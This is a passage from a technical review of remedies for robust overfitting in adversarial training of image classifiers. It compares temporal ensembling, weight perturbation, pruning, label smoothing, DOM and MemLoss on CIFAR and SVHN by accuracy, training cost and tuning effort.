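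Adding temporal ensembling to weight perturbation hardly changed robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint rose from 50.43% to 50.67%, and on CIFAR-100 and SVHN the difference was less than 0.1 points. Temporal ensembling penalises departures from the network's past predictions, and the penalty probably had little effect because weight perturbation already kept the outputs moderate and therefore close to those predictions. However, the penalty's weight in the combined runs was only a tenth of its weight when used alone, so a stronger penalty might have improved robustness more.

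Adding an ordinary cross-entropy loss on natural images to each remedy raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. It also raised the average true-class probability and the share of small-loss images, so it partly undid the remedies' effect.

As a compromise, they replaced the natural image with a boundary example, which is the first perturbed version that the network misclassifies during the attack. The attack passes through this image anyway, so finding it takes almost no extra work. For temporal ensembling, the loss becomes:

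$$L\big(f(x^b),y\big)+w\,\big\|f(x^b)-\hat p^{\,b}\big\|_2^2+L\big(f(x'),y\big)+w\,\big\|f(x')-\hat p\big\|_2^2$$

Here x^b is the boundary example, x′ is the fully perturbed one, and p̂^b and p̂ are running predictions for x^b and the natural image x. Because x^b is a weaker adversarial example than x′, fitting it should help clean accuracy while still training the network to resist some perturbation. Another variant replaces x^b with x. The table gives averages over five runs.

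| Method | CIFAR-10: clean, last | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack, best | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack, last | CIFAR-100: clean, last | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack, best | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling (TE) | 82.73% | 49.99% | 48.95% | 56.94% | 26.19% | 25.10% |
| TE, boundary examples | 84.46% | 50.17% | 48.80% | 58.82% | 25.99% | 24.98% |
| TE, natural images | 85.76% | 50.09% | 48.81% | 60.52% | 25.72% | 24.77% |
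| Weight perturbation (WP) and TE | 80.74% | 50.67% | 50.46% | 57.44% | 27.08% | 26.58% |
| WP and TE, boundary examples | 83.75% | 50.38% | 50.30% | 62.45% | 26.57% | 25.74% |
| WP and TE, natural images | 88.47% | 48.13% | 46.84% | 67.25% | 24.00% | 22.59% |

With weight perturbation, boundary examples are a better compromise than natural images. They add 3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, and reduce accuracy under AutoAttack by less than a point. Natural images add nearly 8 and 10 points of clean accuracy, but lower final robust accuracy by about 4 points on both datasets. They also widen the gap between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10 from 0.21 to 1.29 points.

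With temporal ensembling alone, there is little reason to prefer boundary examples on these two datasets. On CIFAR-10, natural images raise clean accuracy by 3 points and lower accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.1 points. The penalty's weight may explain the difference, because it was ten times larger without weight perturbation and so could limit the increase in confidence from natural images. Natural images did more harm on SVHN, where they lowered temporal ensembling's best accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.81% to 42.42%.

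### Whether rare images bear the cost

Feldman's argument implies that limiting memorisation should reduce clean accuracy mainly on rare images. The most direct evidence comes from early stopping. Xu and colleagues found that performance on typical images began to fall only after epoch 100, when the network started to fit more atypical ones. Stopping before then protects performance on typical images, but they warn that the network then tends not to learn atypical examples at all. It therefore performs poorly on atypical test images, especially on datasets with many of them, such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

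A remedy that limits what the network learns after epoch 100 could have the same effect, although weight perturbation's higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 shows that such a remedy need not lower overall accuracy. Reporting clean accuracy separately for typical and atypical test images would show whether each remedy has this effect.

Lee and colleagues found that difficulty-proportional smoothing made both the easy and the hard CIFAR-10 classes more robust, but they did not report clean accuracy by class. Their pruning experiments partly fill this gap. With TRADES, removing the 5,000 hardest images lowered clean accuracy from 85.66% to 84.07%, and removing the 500 hardest from each class lowered it slightly more, to 83.81%. Spreading the removals evenly did not reduce the drop in accuracy, which suggests that the drop comes from losing the images themselves and not from leaving some classes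 short of data.

The choice of images to prune mattered more. Lee and colleagues also pruned by C-score, which measures how often networks trained without an image classify it correctly. With this method, clean accuracy fell only to 85.35%, but robust accuracy rose by just 0.17 points.

Their simplified model predicts the loss of clean accuracy from pruning. With m normal and n hard training examples, adding hard examples raises overall clean accuracy if:

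$$n^3\le\beta m^3$$

where β is the strength of the non-robust features relative to the robust one. For 10,000 hard and 40,000 normal examples, β only has to be at least 1/64, so the model predicts that pruning lowers clean accuracy in almost any realistic dataset. The derivation is approximate and again needs a classifier with a non-zero bias, so it supports the experiments only weakly.

Limiting memorisation may reduce how much information a network leaks about its training data, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that adversarially trained networks leak more of this information, possibly because they memorise more of their training data. It describes a method by Luo and Li that reduces leakage by reducing the influence of examples with high memorisation scores, while preserving both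 robustness and clean accuracy.

### Training time, storage and tuning

Lin and colleagues timed DOM in natural training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and one GPU. The table gives seconds per epoch. DOM starts only after the warm-up, which takes up the first half of the run.

| Method | Before warm-up ends | After warm-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 6.28 | 6.26 | 6.27 |
| DOM, removal | 6.28 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
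| AugMix alone | 12.55 | 12.76 | 12.66 |
| DOM, AugMix | 6.28 | 28.45 | 17.37 |
| RandAugment alone | 8.29 | 8.27 | 8.28 |
| DOM, RandAugment | 6.24 | 12.75 | 9.50 |

Removing images adds almost no training time, but it doesn't save any either, because the algorithm computes every image's loss before discarding any. Repeated augmentation is slower. DOM with AugMix takes 37% longer than ordinary AugMix, and DOM with RandAugment takes 15% longer than ordinary RandAugment. Over 300 epochs, plain training takes about 31 minutes and DOM with AugMix about 87.

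Lin and colleagues argue that the overhead matters less in adversarial training, where generating the attacks already takes most of the time. This is reasonable for multi-step training. If an attack step takes as long as an ordinary update, an epoch with 10-step PGD would take about 69 seconds on the same machine, and DOM's extra 4.7 seconds with AugMix would add 7%. An RS-FGSM epoch would take about 12.5 seconds, so the same 4.7 seconds would add more than a third. DOM with AugMix also allows up to five attempts per image with RS-FGSM, instead of three. With RandAugment, which worked better with RS-FGSM, the extra 1.2 seconds would add about 10%.

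Adversarial weight perturbation added about 8% to training time in the original experiments, while distillation requires training one or two teacher models first. Difficulty-proportional smoothing needs one more pass of each natural image through the network during the scoring epochs, but it does not need a second training run. Lee and colleagues got 53.69% robust accuracy when they restarted training from scratch with the difficulty scores already known, slightly below the 54.03% from a single run.

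Early stopping is the only remedy here that can save time. In the usual 200-epoch training run, robust accuracy peaks shortly after epoch 100, so stopping there avoids almost half of the computation. A method that only preserves this peak accuracy until epoch 200 takes about twice as long for the same robustness.

Storage is rarely a problem on small datasets. Temporal ensembling stores one probability per class for each image. In 32-bit numbers, this takes 2 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and 20 megabytes for CIFAR-100, but it would take 4 gigabytes for a million images in 1,000 classes. Difficulty-proportional smoothing stores one number per image, and DOM stores none because it recomputes each loss.

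Tuning can take more compute than the method itself. DOM uses a separate threshold for each combination of dataset and training type, and its augmentation version also needs a strength and a maximum number of attempts. The adaptive threshold avoids some of this tuning, but most of the robust overfitting remained when it was used. For difficulty-proportional smoothing, Lee and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, they used 0.7 with PGD training and 0.3 with TRADES.

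Training the wide network for 200 epochs took 47 hours on one GPU, so a 110-epoch run would take about 26 hours. Five separate runs to compare values of λ would take more than five days. But smoothing starts only at epoch 90, so the runs could share their first 90 epochs, and each additional setting would then take less than 5 hours. Sharing epochs would save less time with DOM or MLCAT, because DOM starts halfway through training and MLCAT acts from the beginning.

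### Comparison with more data

More training images could reduce memorisation by letting the network learn a rare image's features from similar images. Lee and colleagues tested their smoothing with robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images to the training set. They used a million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Robust accuracy was 57.26%, compared with 54.08% for TRADES without the extra images. This 3.2-point difference is almost three times the gain from adding smoothing to TRADES.

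The methods still combine. The table shows what happened when they smoothed the labels of only some of the images.

| Images with smoothed labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.82% | 57.26% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 84.36% | 57.35% |
| Generated images | 85.20% | 57.62% |
| Both | 84.43% | 57.81% |

Smoothing the original images produced the whole gain when there was no extra data, but added only 0.09 points once generated images were included. Lee and colleagues suggest that regularising only the originals makes the network depend more on the generated images. Alternatively, the generated images may have already reduced the need to memorise hard originals. Smoothing the generated images helped more, perhaps because some were ambiguous or had wrong labels. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

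With extra data, smoothing added 0.55 points in total, half its gain without extra data. The gain may be smaller because more data leaves less for smoothing to correct. However, smoothing also added 0.55 points to adversarial weight perturbation, which used no extra images, so the gain may shrink with any stronger starting method. Pruning seems less useful with large datasets, where *PUMA* found that it no longer improved robustness.

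More data does not automatically prevent a late decline, which Rice and colleagues still saw after adding 500,000 images.

Augmentation can also add variety without new images. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* combined weight averaging with cutout, mixup and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. According to Lee and colleagues, the combination significantly improved robust accuracy, and averaging worked best when robust accuracy held steady between training iterations. This makes sense because an average of good checkpoints should be better than one that includes overfitted checkpoints.

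Methods that limit memorisation could help weight averaging in the same way. Adding weight averaging to difficulty-proportional smoothing gained about 2 points without extra images. Memorisation control may therefore be more useful combined with averaging than in place of it.

### Reusing old adversarial examples

Adversarial training normally discards each perturbed image after one update. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) keep these images and use them as additional data. They argue that a network adjusting to its newest adversarial examples can become vulnerable again to earlier ones. In a small two-dimensional problem, the decision boundary after epoch 116 misclassified some examples from epoch 115. Despite its name, the method gives the network more examples to remember rather than limiting memorisation.

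MemLoss adds a term to an existing loss such as that of TRADES:

$$\beta'\,\big(1-p_y(x'')\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'')\big)$$

Here x″ is the adversarial example of the same image from the previous epoch, and p_y(x″) is the probability the network currently assigns to its true class. The KL term compares the network's output on x″ with its output on the natural image x. The factor in front gives more weight to old examples that still fool the network. The factor is 0.1 when the true-class probability is 0.9, and 0.8 when the probability is 0.2.

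Mahdi and colleagues tested the term with TRADES and HAT, a method designed to avoid unnecessarily wide margins between classes. The table gives the clean accuracy of 18-layer residual networks on the three datasets, followed by their accuracy under AutoAttack (AA).

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-100: clean | SVHN: clean | CIFAR-10: AA | CIFAR-100: AA | SVHN: AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
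| Plain adversarial training | 84.16% | 54.94% | 92.23% | 45.83% | 21.04% | 41.76% |
| TRADES | 82.85% | 54.26% | 90.49% | 48.84% | 21.98% | 49.65% |
| TRADES with MemLoss | 83.08% | 56.81% | 90.10% | 49.79% | 24.24% | 51.58% |
| HAT | 84.35% | 55.99% | 91.79% | 47.41% | 21.74% | 51.13% |
| HAT with MemLoss | 85.51% | 59.84% | 91.40% | 49.24% | 22.76% | 51.71% |

Adding MemLoss to HAT improved both clean and robust accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets. On SVHN it improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points, so the claim that HAT with MemLoss has the best clean accuracy on every dataset is wrong.

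The gains in robust accuracy seem real, since they also appear under AutoAttack, and a stronger PGD attack made little difference on a MemLoss network. Increasing the PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy from 52.23% to 52.10%, and using 20 random restarts instead of one lowered it to 51.82%.

The baselines are the weaker part of the evidence, because Mahdi and colleagues used early stopping for every method but did not compare MemLoss with weight perturbation, temporal ensembling or any other remedy for robust overfitting. They chose checkpoints by test-set performance and did not report variation between runs. They also did not report results at the last checkpoint, so the experiments do not show whether MemLoss reduces the decline in robust accuracy late in training.

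Their plain baseline is also low. Hameed and Buesser reached 25.05% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 with plain adversarial training, using a ResNet-18 and a longer schedule, which is higher than either MemLoss result. Weight perturbation with boundary examples reached 62.50% clean and 26.57% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, higher than both MemLoss networks on both measures. On CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling with natural images reached 85.62% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, slightly better than HAT with MemLoss.

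Storing the old images takes about 600 megabytes on CIFAR-10. Reusing them requires no new attack, but the network still has to process each one again during training. Mahdi and colleagues found that keeping examples from more than one earlier epoch increased storage and computation without improving the results.
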